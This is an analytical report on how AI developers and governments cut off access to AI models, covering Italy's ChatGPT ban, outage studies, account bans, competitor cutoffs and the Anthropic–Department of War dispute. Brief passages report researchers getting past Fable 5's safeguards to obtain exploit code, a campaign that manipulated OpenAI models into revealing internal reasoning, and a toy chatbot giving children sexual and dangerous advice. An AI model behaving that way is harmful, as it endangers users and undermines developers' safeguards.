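The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT affected software developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They published two versions of the study, with very different results. The first, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared Italian users with users in Austria and France, in a sample of over 8,000. It found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

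That figure is based only on how likely users who listed an employer or other organisation were to publish a release, meaning a packaged version of a program that others can install. About 2.4% of these users did so on an average day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The researchers found no clear effect on these users' total activity, and no effect on users who listed no organisation.

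*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) is the second version and replaced the first. It covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison countries. It measures how Italian users' activity changed from the four working days before the ban to the four after it, then subtracts the change in the other countries over the same days. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

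The study found no significant overall effect. About 23% of developers produced some output on an average day, and the ban raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a relative fall of about 4% to a relative rise of about 9%, so the ban is very unlikely to have stopped a large share of these developers from working.

Some kinds of work did change. The probability that Italian users closed issues (reports of bugs and other tasks) fell by about a third of the average rate. But less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce output in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. ChatGPT made many programming mistakes in 2023, so beginners may have spent more time on its faulty answers than they saved by using it. It may also have distracted them.

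The ban was a mild test of dependence. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, as well as Claude and Google's Bard. Many people also seem to have got around the ban, since Google searches for virtual private networks and use of the anonymity network Tor jumped in Italy. *Beyond Code* (2025) cautions that a few days may be too short to capture the full effect, because software projects go through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few companies could have built much around it.

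Investors nevertheless thought the ban would hurt some companies. Ni et al. (2023) found that shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI lost about 9% relative to those with less exposure during the ban, and that smaller and newer firms did worst. Share prices reflect what investors expect, which may include further regulation, so the 9% doesn't measure lost output. The same study also found that analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies, which is a more direct measure of work.

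### What happens during outages

Service outages are useful to researchers because they are unexpected and unrelated to any particular customer's behavior. Several studies use them to measure how much financial trading relies on AI. Professor Lin's team at Singapore Management University found that ChatGPT outages reduced stock trading by roughly 10% of its average volume. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* examines small investors' trades in five-minute intervals and finds 5.6% less volume and 6.3% fewer trades while ChatGPT was down.

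These drops are averages over everyone in the market, including people who never use ChatGPT. A 10% fall could mean that a fifth of trading relied on ChatGPT and half of those trades didn't happen, or that a tenth did and none of those trades happened. Some of the missing trades may have taken place a few hours later.

Automated trading seems much less affected by AI outages. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, includes a study of bots that trade on blockchains. Some exploit price differences between markets, while others place orders just before and after someone else's trade to profit from the price movement it causes. Both kinds ran within a few percent of their normal rates while an AI provider was down. The main comparison with nearby days rules out a fall in activity of more than about a tenth.

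The bots presumably kept going because they run on ordinary code and don't consult an AI model before each trade. A suspension could affect two companies differently for the same reason, even if they pay Anthropic the same amount. A company that used Claude to write its payroll software would keep the software, and might not notice any problem until it needed a repair. At a company whose software sends every payslip to Claude for checking, payroll could stop the same day.

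In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked heavy users of AI language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. The ten people whose results they analysed made at least five diary entries a day and gave interviews afterwards. They kept working, but often more slowly and to a lower standard. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, another gave up on organising information, and a private English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. A few asked colleagues for help and found them more useful than the AI.

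Ten volunteers, six of them students, can't represent a company's workforce. The study may also have missed the most dependent people. One participant said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

The participants also knew that they would get their AI models back after four days, and one admitted to putting work off until then. Studies of short outages generally have this problem, because people can postpone some work for an afternoon but not for three months. But a long suspension would also give customers time to find a replacement, so the daily loss might rise at first and then fall. Studies of outages that last hours can't show when it would start to fall.

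### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 lasted for weeks rather than hours. The company had released both on 9 June, using the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use. Its safeguards diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend against cyberattacks.

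Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it issued an export-control directive, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The government has not published it, and Perez notes that its legal basis remains unstated.

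The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that evening, leaving customers with older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic complied under protest. It called the bypass narrow and later found in tests that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

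Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic could evidently serve a list of known organisations even though it couldn't sort its general users by nationality. A developer could draw up such a list in advance, as the developer in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario did for emergency services.

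The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, nearly nineteen days after its withdrawal, and Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Using several clouds would not have protected a customer from the suspension.

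Fable 5 also behaved slightly differently after the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Opus 4.8 would handle the blocked requests instead. Customers whose products relied on Fable 5 would therefore have had to retest those products.

Neither of Anthropic's statements includes figures on where customers went in the meantime. The most likely destination is Opus 4.8, because it required no new contract and earlier Claude users who switched had mostly moved to other Claude models. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was not an easy alternative, because OpenAI had limited it to vetted partners at the government's request and didn't release it to the public until July. OpenRouter's daily usage figures for those three weeks could show how many of its customers moved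 to another developer.

Anthropic's pricing of Fable 5 offers weak evidence that some subscribers could have left. Anthropic had planned to remove the model from its subscription plans and charge for it by usage, but in July it decided to keep it in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that competition from GPT-5.6 had made the original plan untenable. If he is right, Anthropic believed that many subscribers would switch over a change in price. That is one commentator's reading, and it concerns subscribers more than companies that have built products on the model.

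The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model from everyone within hours, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer would choose to do so. Anthropic was obeying a government order, so it didn't have to weigh lost revenue or angry customers against the benefits of acting, and it could point to the order if anyone complained. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. His resistance may have had little to do with customers' dependence, since Anthropic also thought the risk was small.

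Customers also had only three days to become dependent on the new models. Fradkin found that usage of a new model typically takes a few weeks to level off, and building a product around one can take much longer. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but a model can reach that many people before any of them has reorganised their work around it.

Most customers could go back to the model they had been using the week before. An order covering every Claude model would have been a far harder test, because customers would have had to switch developers or stop work. Nineteen days might have been enough for a company like Verint to adapt some of its prompts, but not for the military contractors who expected certifying a replacement to take a year or more.

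## Whom AI developers have cut off so far

Unlike the withdrawal of Fable 5, most cutoffs are the developer's own choice, and enforcement records give some idea of whom developers cut off. If dependence makes developers back down, as the illustrative model assumes, they should mostly cut off small or anonymous customers, and rarely large ones that have built the developer's AI into their operations.

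### Banned accounts

Anthropic (2026) reported in its half-yearly Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earlier figures come from the Hub's February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
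| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump. The bans cover breaches of its usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves, so someone who signs up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who asks for help with a weapon. Both 2025 editions mentioned only the usage policy, so the figures may not be comparable over time. Child abuse material probably accounts for very little of the total. Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about one for every 750 bans.

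Anthropic's count of banned accounts also doesn't separate free accounts from paying businesses. Even if it did, it wouldn't show how many customers were banned, because one company may have hundreds of accounts and one spammer may open thousands. But 11.4 million bans in six months is about 63,000 a day, too many for any company to weigh the commercial consequences of each one. Anthropic must have been able to lose almost all of these accounts at very little cost.

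OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 child-safety reports for the same six months and counts of government requests for user data, but no total for banned accounts or appeals. European law requires OpenAI to disclose more about its users in the EU. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, those figures cover ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and a forum for developers. They don't cover the programming interface (API) that businesses use to build products on OpenAI's models, so they leave out most of the customers whose dependence matters here. The totals also overstate how many people lost access, because OpenAI records warnings as suspensions and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions.

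Nearly all the individual cases in OpenAI's threat reports involve people hiding who they are. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group produced social media comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a fake think tank. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and it has more reason to publicise a foreign influence campaign than a paying customer's breach of its terms.

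### Businesses that lost access over misuse

AI developers are publicly known to have suspended only a few businesses for breaking a usage policy, all of them small. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended Delphi, a startup that had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that impersonated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips in the US (AI News, 2024). The bot told visitors it was a chatbot, but it still broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced whether or when it lifted the suspension.

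The best-documented case is FoloToy, a Singapore company that makes an AI teddy bear called Kumma. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published the results of its conversations with the bear. When Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, it explained sexual fetishes in detail and asked which the user thought would be the most fun to explore. When it ran on a model from the French developer Mistral, it gave tips on finding knives, pills and matches.

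OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG's report, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. PIRG announced the suspension on 14 November, as CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reports. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but Futurism reported that it then pulled all its products.

FoloToy soon began selling its toys again after what it called "a full week of rigorous review", in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* found that FoloToy's web portal now let owners run Kumma on either of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which would mean the suspension had lasted about two weeks at most. But neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access, and Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion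 Grows* notes that Agence France-Presse and the South China Morning Post reported that FoloToy's website instead named Coze, a service from the Chinese company ByteDance.

The suspension looks like a weak punishment on either account. If OpenAI restored access, it did so after a very short audit, and Landymore thought most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's own newer models. If FoloToy moved to Coze, it replaced OpenAI within days. FoloToy never depended much on OpenAI, since it already offered a model from Mistral. It lost sales in the weeks before Christmas, but the bad publicity alone might have caused that.

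The case also suggests that developers know little about their smaller business customers. PIRG later tried signing up with five AI developers. Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and that only Anthropic asked what the testers intended to do with its models. A small company that loses its account could probably open another under a different name. In December 2025, according to Ars Technica, OpenAI was still looking into whether Alilo, another toymaker, was using its API.

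As of December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have suspended a large enterprise with deeply integrated AI systems for misusing a model. OpenAI was entering a major partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers, when it suspended FoloToy, and Futurism expected the suspension to increase pressure on OpenAI to police its business customers strictly. Nobody has reported that Mattel broke OpenAI's policies. If one of Mattel's toys did what FoloToy's Kumma did, OpenAI's response would be far better evidence about large customers than anything now on record.

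### Why the pattern proves little

The record matches the prediction, but it would probably look much the same if developers treated every customer alike. Suppose a developer has 300,000 business customers, 300 of them large, and suspends one in every thousand each year regardless of size. It would suspend about 300 small customers a year and one large customer about every three years. These numbers are invented, but any developer that ignores size and has many more small customers than large ones should expect most of those it suspends to be small.

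Large customers may also break the rules less often. A bank has lawyers and compliance staff who read the usage policy before anyone builds a product, whereas a four-person startup may never read it. Some large customers negotiate different rules, so a use that would get a small company suspended might not be a breach for them.

When a large customer breaks the rules, the developer is more likely to have someone to call. An account manager can ask the customer to shut down one workload, and nobody outside the two companies will hear about it. This might be good enforcement, since it stops the misuse without interrupting the customer's other work. It might also be the quiet settlement that bargaining theory predicts when a developer is afraid to act. Public statistics can't distinguish between the two because they don't include private warnings.

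Developers may also find less of the misuse by large customers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page describes automated systems, human reviewers and reports from users. Reports work best for products that outsiders can see. PIRG could talk to Kumma, but it couldn't test software that an insurer uses internally to score its policyholders. The software's requests might look ordinary to an automated system if the abuse lies in what the insurer does with the answers.

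A proper test would compare how a developer treated customers of different sizes after confirming that they had committed similar breaches. It would count private warnings and scoped suspensions as well as full suspensions, and record how long each lasted. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish such figures without naming customers. If large customers received warnings for breaches that got small customers suspended, that would support the prediction, although size isn't the same as dependence, and the developer might just be protecting its revenue.

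### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

The legal scholar Oren Perez studied a broader version of the question using harmful incidents instead of enforcement statistics. He drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

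The models first judged whether an AI system was central to the harm, which left 1,213 incidents. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything: an automatic cutoff inside the system, a private decision such as a developer withdrawing its product, a cutoff by a cloud provider or other platform, a court order, or a government order. Finally, they judged whether stopping it would have been feasible and, where no means of doing so existed, whether the missing element was technical or legal.

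Nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of the retained incidents (about 970). For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system. For physical harms and for agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity. Perez counted a system as agentic if it pursued a goal over several steps and acted on the world with limited human supervision, a definition that includes self-driving cars but not automatic emergency braking.

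Perez also found that harmful systems more often kept running because people lacked the technical or legal capacity to stop them than because someone who could have stopped them didn't. A developer that hesitates to cut off a dependent customer is an example of the second, less common case, so reluctance is probably not the main reason that harmful AI systems in general keep running. It could still be the main reason among large business customers, because the contract already gives the developer authority to suspend them and, if the developer hosts the model, it usually has the technical means too.

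The 80% figure does not measure how often developers let misusers carry on, because the database includes car crashes and faulty government algorithms, and many of those systems had no usage policy or outside developer. The database also contains only publicly reported incidents. It would omit a private suspension that prevented a scandal, so it may make stops look rarer than they are.

The classifications are uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but two coders who both choose "no stop" most of the time will often agree by chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given these figures, chance alone would have produced agreement about 63% of the time. Kappa tends to look low when one answer dominates, so "no stop" would probably remain the most common outcome under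 other coding rules, though its share could change considerably.

The finding about what was missing is weaker because it depends on the feasibility question, on which the models agreed only about 60% of the time (kappa 0.32). Perez resolved disagreements with rules he fixed before applying them to the whole set, which limits his freedom to choose a convenient answer. But he wrote the rules after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. The two language models may also make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy.

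### Mistaken lockouts

Even if harmful systems usually keep running, one argument against cutting off access more readily is that developers already cut off many people by mistake. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, about 0.4% of the bans it issued in that period. The true error rate is probably higher, because many people with a good case never appeal. But it is probably well below 10.6%, the share of appeals that succeeded, because people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to appeal than spammers.

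Some mistakes affect many accounts at once. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a support staff member wrote that the company had resolved a known issue that led to incorrect deactivations. Another support reply, in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, mentioned a "mass suspension event" in 2026. Both threads concern individual users.

Confirmed mistakes that locked out a whole company are harder to find. In April 2026 someone at an agricultural technology firm wrote in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that about 70 Claude users there had lost access at once. The firm's administrators could no longer see its usage or billing, because Anthropic had banned their email addresses too. The writer wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban, and said that Anthropic hadn't replied to the firm's messages. This is only the writer's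 account, and the ban may have been justified.

Even so, the post describes a cutoff that would do little to enforce a usage policy, because a customer that doesn't know which rule it broke can't start obeying it. Other companies reading the post would learn mainly that they might lose Claude without warning, and the writer asked whether a business could trust its daily work to such a platform. If the account is accurate, it also suggests that Anthropic sometimes cuts off an identifiable business with dozens of users. An automated system may have made the decision without anyone considering how much the firm relied on Claude.

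Customers may also have limited control over whether they comply. Pandit and colleagues found that the consumer terms they studied make users solely responsible for keeping a model's outputs within the provider's rules. Users who fail risk losing their accounts, even though they have no information about how the model works and can't control it. The study excluded business contracts, but FoloToy was in a partly similar position. It chose to put GPT-4o in a children's toy and could have tested it better, but OpenAI had trained the model that talked about fetishes.

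### Cutoffs that serve the developer's own business

Another argument against easy cutoffs is that a developer can use them against its competitors. The clearest example is Windsurf, a startup that ran its coding tool by default on a version of Claude it had adapted. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) point out in *AI Neutrality* that Anthropic had another motive, because it was selling its own coding tool, Claude Code.

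Anthropic later restricted much larger companies. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its release. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor to help train and test its own model. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was itself Anthropic's customer, so Anthropic was evidently able to block a single company that reached Claude through an intermediary. A developer could use the same ability to suspend only the company responsible for misuse.

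These cases complicate the prediction that developers spare large or dependent customers. OpenAI and xAI are large, though neither was likely to stop working without Claude. Windsurf depended on Claude much more, and Anthropic cut it off anyway. Unlike in a misuse case, Anthropic stood to gain by weakening a competitor, or at least by not helping one. In the illustrative model, that gain offset some of the loss that would normally make a developer hesitate. Anthropic would have no such gain from cutting off an equally dependent customer that broke the usage policy but competed with nobody, so the Windsurf case is poor evidence that it would do so.

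Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule, modelled on the principle that broadband companies should treat all internet traffic fairly. A developer could not unreasonably favour some customers over others in similar situations on price, speed or quality of service, and its own products would count as customers. They worry about slowdowns as well as cutoffs, because a startup might never discover that a developer was deliberately giving it worse service. They also argue that even without a lasting monopoly, having the best model for a few months might be enough for a developer to push a rival application out of the market.

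The developers' main reply is that no company should have to supply its competitors. After the Windsurf cutoff, Anthropic's chief science officer said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Developers also fear, with reason, that rivals will copy their models by training on the models' answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that manipulated the company's models into revealing their internal reasoning, which can help others reproduce the models' abilities.

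This defence applies well to the cutoff of xAI, which was using Claude to develop its own model, but less well to that of Windsurf, which was selling an application. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build a competing "product or service", while the restrictions that Brookings quotes from Google and OpenAI concern competing models. As Anthropic moves into legal and financial software, its terms could cover many customers that have no interest in copying Claude.

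Brookings doubts that cutting off a competitor will achieve much, because application companies can switch to another leading model or to a cheap Chinese one. This argument is more convincing for a coding tool that already supports several models than for a company in Windsurf's position. All three leading developers sell coding tools and restrict competitors, so a company that competes with one of them may be competing with the others too. Brookings sees little chance of help from current US antitrust law or from Congress.

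A neutrality rule needn't prevent suspensions over misuse. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that developers may refuse to serve terrorists and criminal groups, and a customer that breaks a reasonable usage policy isn't in the same situation as one that obeys it. But the rule would presumably let a suspended customer object that a competitor had done the same thing and kept its access. If OpenAI suspended a small toymaker, it would then need a good reason not to suspend Mattel for the same breach. That could make the threat of suspension more believable to large customers or make OpenAI more lenient with small ones.

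## The dispute between Anthropic and the US military

In early 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop the last two restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused. The government then banned the company's products but ordered it to keep supplying them to the military for up to six months. Anthropic sued in two courts, so much of the evidence is now public.

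### How Claude came into military use

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

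Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Judge Lin found no sign that the department saw any supply-chain risk in Anthropic before March 2026.

Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave its ordinary customers. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Department of War's platform partners allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that in lethal autonomous warfare, Claude could identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack and launch the weapon on its own. Both limits were only contractual,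 because Anthropic could not see or block what the department did with Claude Gov.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

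Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law didn't satisfy him. A customer could keep that promise and still carry out surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prevent. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it couldn't accept Anthropic's terms.

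A military operation added to the department's worries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the appeals court's opinion, describes how an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

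Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Judge Lin noted that the record doesn't show what the executive was worried about, or that Anthropic did anything to stop the use. Before the department took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to the use.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold veto power over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency.

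Hegseth also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the President require companies to put government orders first. The government never carried out the threat, so no court has had to decide whether the law could force a developer to change its usage policy.

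Hegseth was threatening to expel Anthropic as a danger, but also to force it to supply the military because its product was needed. Judge Lin later treated this contradiction as evidence that officials didn't really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. The two threats were fairly consistent as bargaining tactics, though. A customer that badly needs a product has more reason to fear its supplier, and either measure would have stopped Anthropic from continuing to sell Claude to the military with two limits attached.

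### An order to stop and an order to continue

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Department of War would have six months to phase it out. If Anthropic wasn't helpful during that period, Trump wrote, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply", with civil and criminal consequences.

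Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also announced that Anthropic would continue to serve the department for no more than six months. The department was ending the relationship but claimed the right to decide when the service would stop.

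Anthropic pointed out this contradiction when it asked the appeals court for an emergency stay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department was requiring Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael finished a four-page risk assessment on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

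### How much the military depended on Claude

Michael has publicly described his alarm at discovering how heavily the department relied on Anthropic. He was in a position to know, but he was also the official who negotiated with the company and wrote the case for excluding it. A high estimate of the department's dependence made Anthropic's restrictions look more dangerous.

The military's actions are better evidence of dependence. US forces kept using Claude in the campaign against Iran after Trump had ordered agencies to stop. This didn't violate his order, which allowed for a phase-out. It suggests that commanders didn't want to give up Claude in the middle of a war, though it doesn't show that they couldn't have fought without it.

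Several civilian agencies removed Claude much faster. According to Judge Lin's order, the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, blocked Claude on the day of Trump's announcement. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, apparently before it knew what would stop working, and on 2 March told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

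The ban also disrupted companies that sold Claude-based products to the government. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that some of their members had to re-engineer their products to keep their defence contracts. The associations supported Anthropic's case, so they had reason to emphasise the disruption, but a supplier that had built Claude into its software would clearly have had to rework that software.

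Public estimates of how long the military would need to replace Claude vary from about a month to 18 months, partly because "replacing" Claude can mean several different jobs.

| Job | Time | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off access | Hours to days | What several civilian agencies did |
| Installing another model | About a month | The shortest public estimate, which is plausible for this job alone |
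| Rebuilding workflows and retraining staff | No separate figure | Depends on how much each unit has built around Claude |
| Removing Claude from every military system | 180 days | The department's own deadline |
| Certifying a replacement for an existing system | 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security, speaking to Reuters |
| Clearing a new supplier for classified projects | 18 months | The time Anthropic's own vetting took |

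The whole process could take less time than the sum of these steps, because the department could retrain staff while it tested a new model, and a supplier that already had a clearance could skip the last step. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on the same day as Trump's order, so the department had at least one willing replacement immediately. The department could presumably also speed up some certification in an emergency, since it controls much of the process.

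The 180 days were a deadline rather than an estimate of how long the work would take. If Saunders's estimate is right, a unit that met the deadline could have gone another six to twelve months without a certified replacement. It would then have had to use an uncertified model, go back to manual work or ask for more time.

The deadline fell at the beginning of September, and it is unclear how much of Claude the department had removed by then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But the government's lawyers argued in the California case that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and in late August Judge Lin still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use". The lawyers' account is probably more reliable on the contracts, because they represented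 the party that would have cancelled them. The department doesn't appear to have published figures on how much of Claude remained on its systems in late 2026.

While part of the government was trying to remove Anthropic's older models, others in the government evidently wanted its best one, Mythos. According to news reports from April that Judge Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. White House officials also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos that month.

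### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic received two letters on 4 March designating it a supply chain risk, each based on a different law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The company had to challenge one in the federal district court in northern California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It won the California case and lost the other.

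In the California case, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation before her on 26 March, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. She concluded that Congress was concerned with covert acts such as hacking. A supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on particular contract terms.

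Judge Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth and Trump had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology in their orders, and Michael's assessment included the company's statements to the press as part of the risk. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract terms in private. She rejected that argument because Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years without trouble, and because officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public.

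The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. By then Anthropic had submitted evidence that it couldn't reach models already running on military systems, and the government didn't contest that evidence.

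Judge Lin's ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude, but it prevented the government from using its wider powers to punish Anthropic, including through Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company. The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised that ban.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. MeriTalk described the combined effect of the two courts' decisions that month: Anthropic could work with other agencies but not on Defense Department contracts, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

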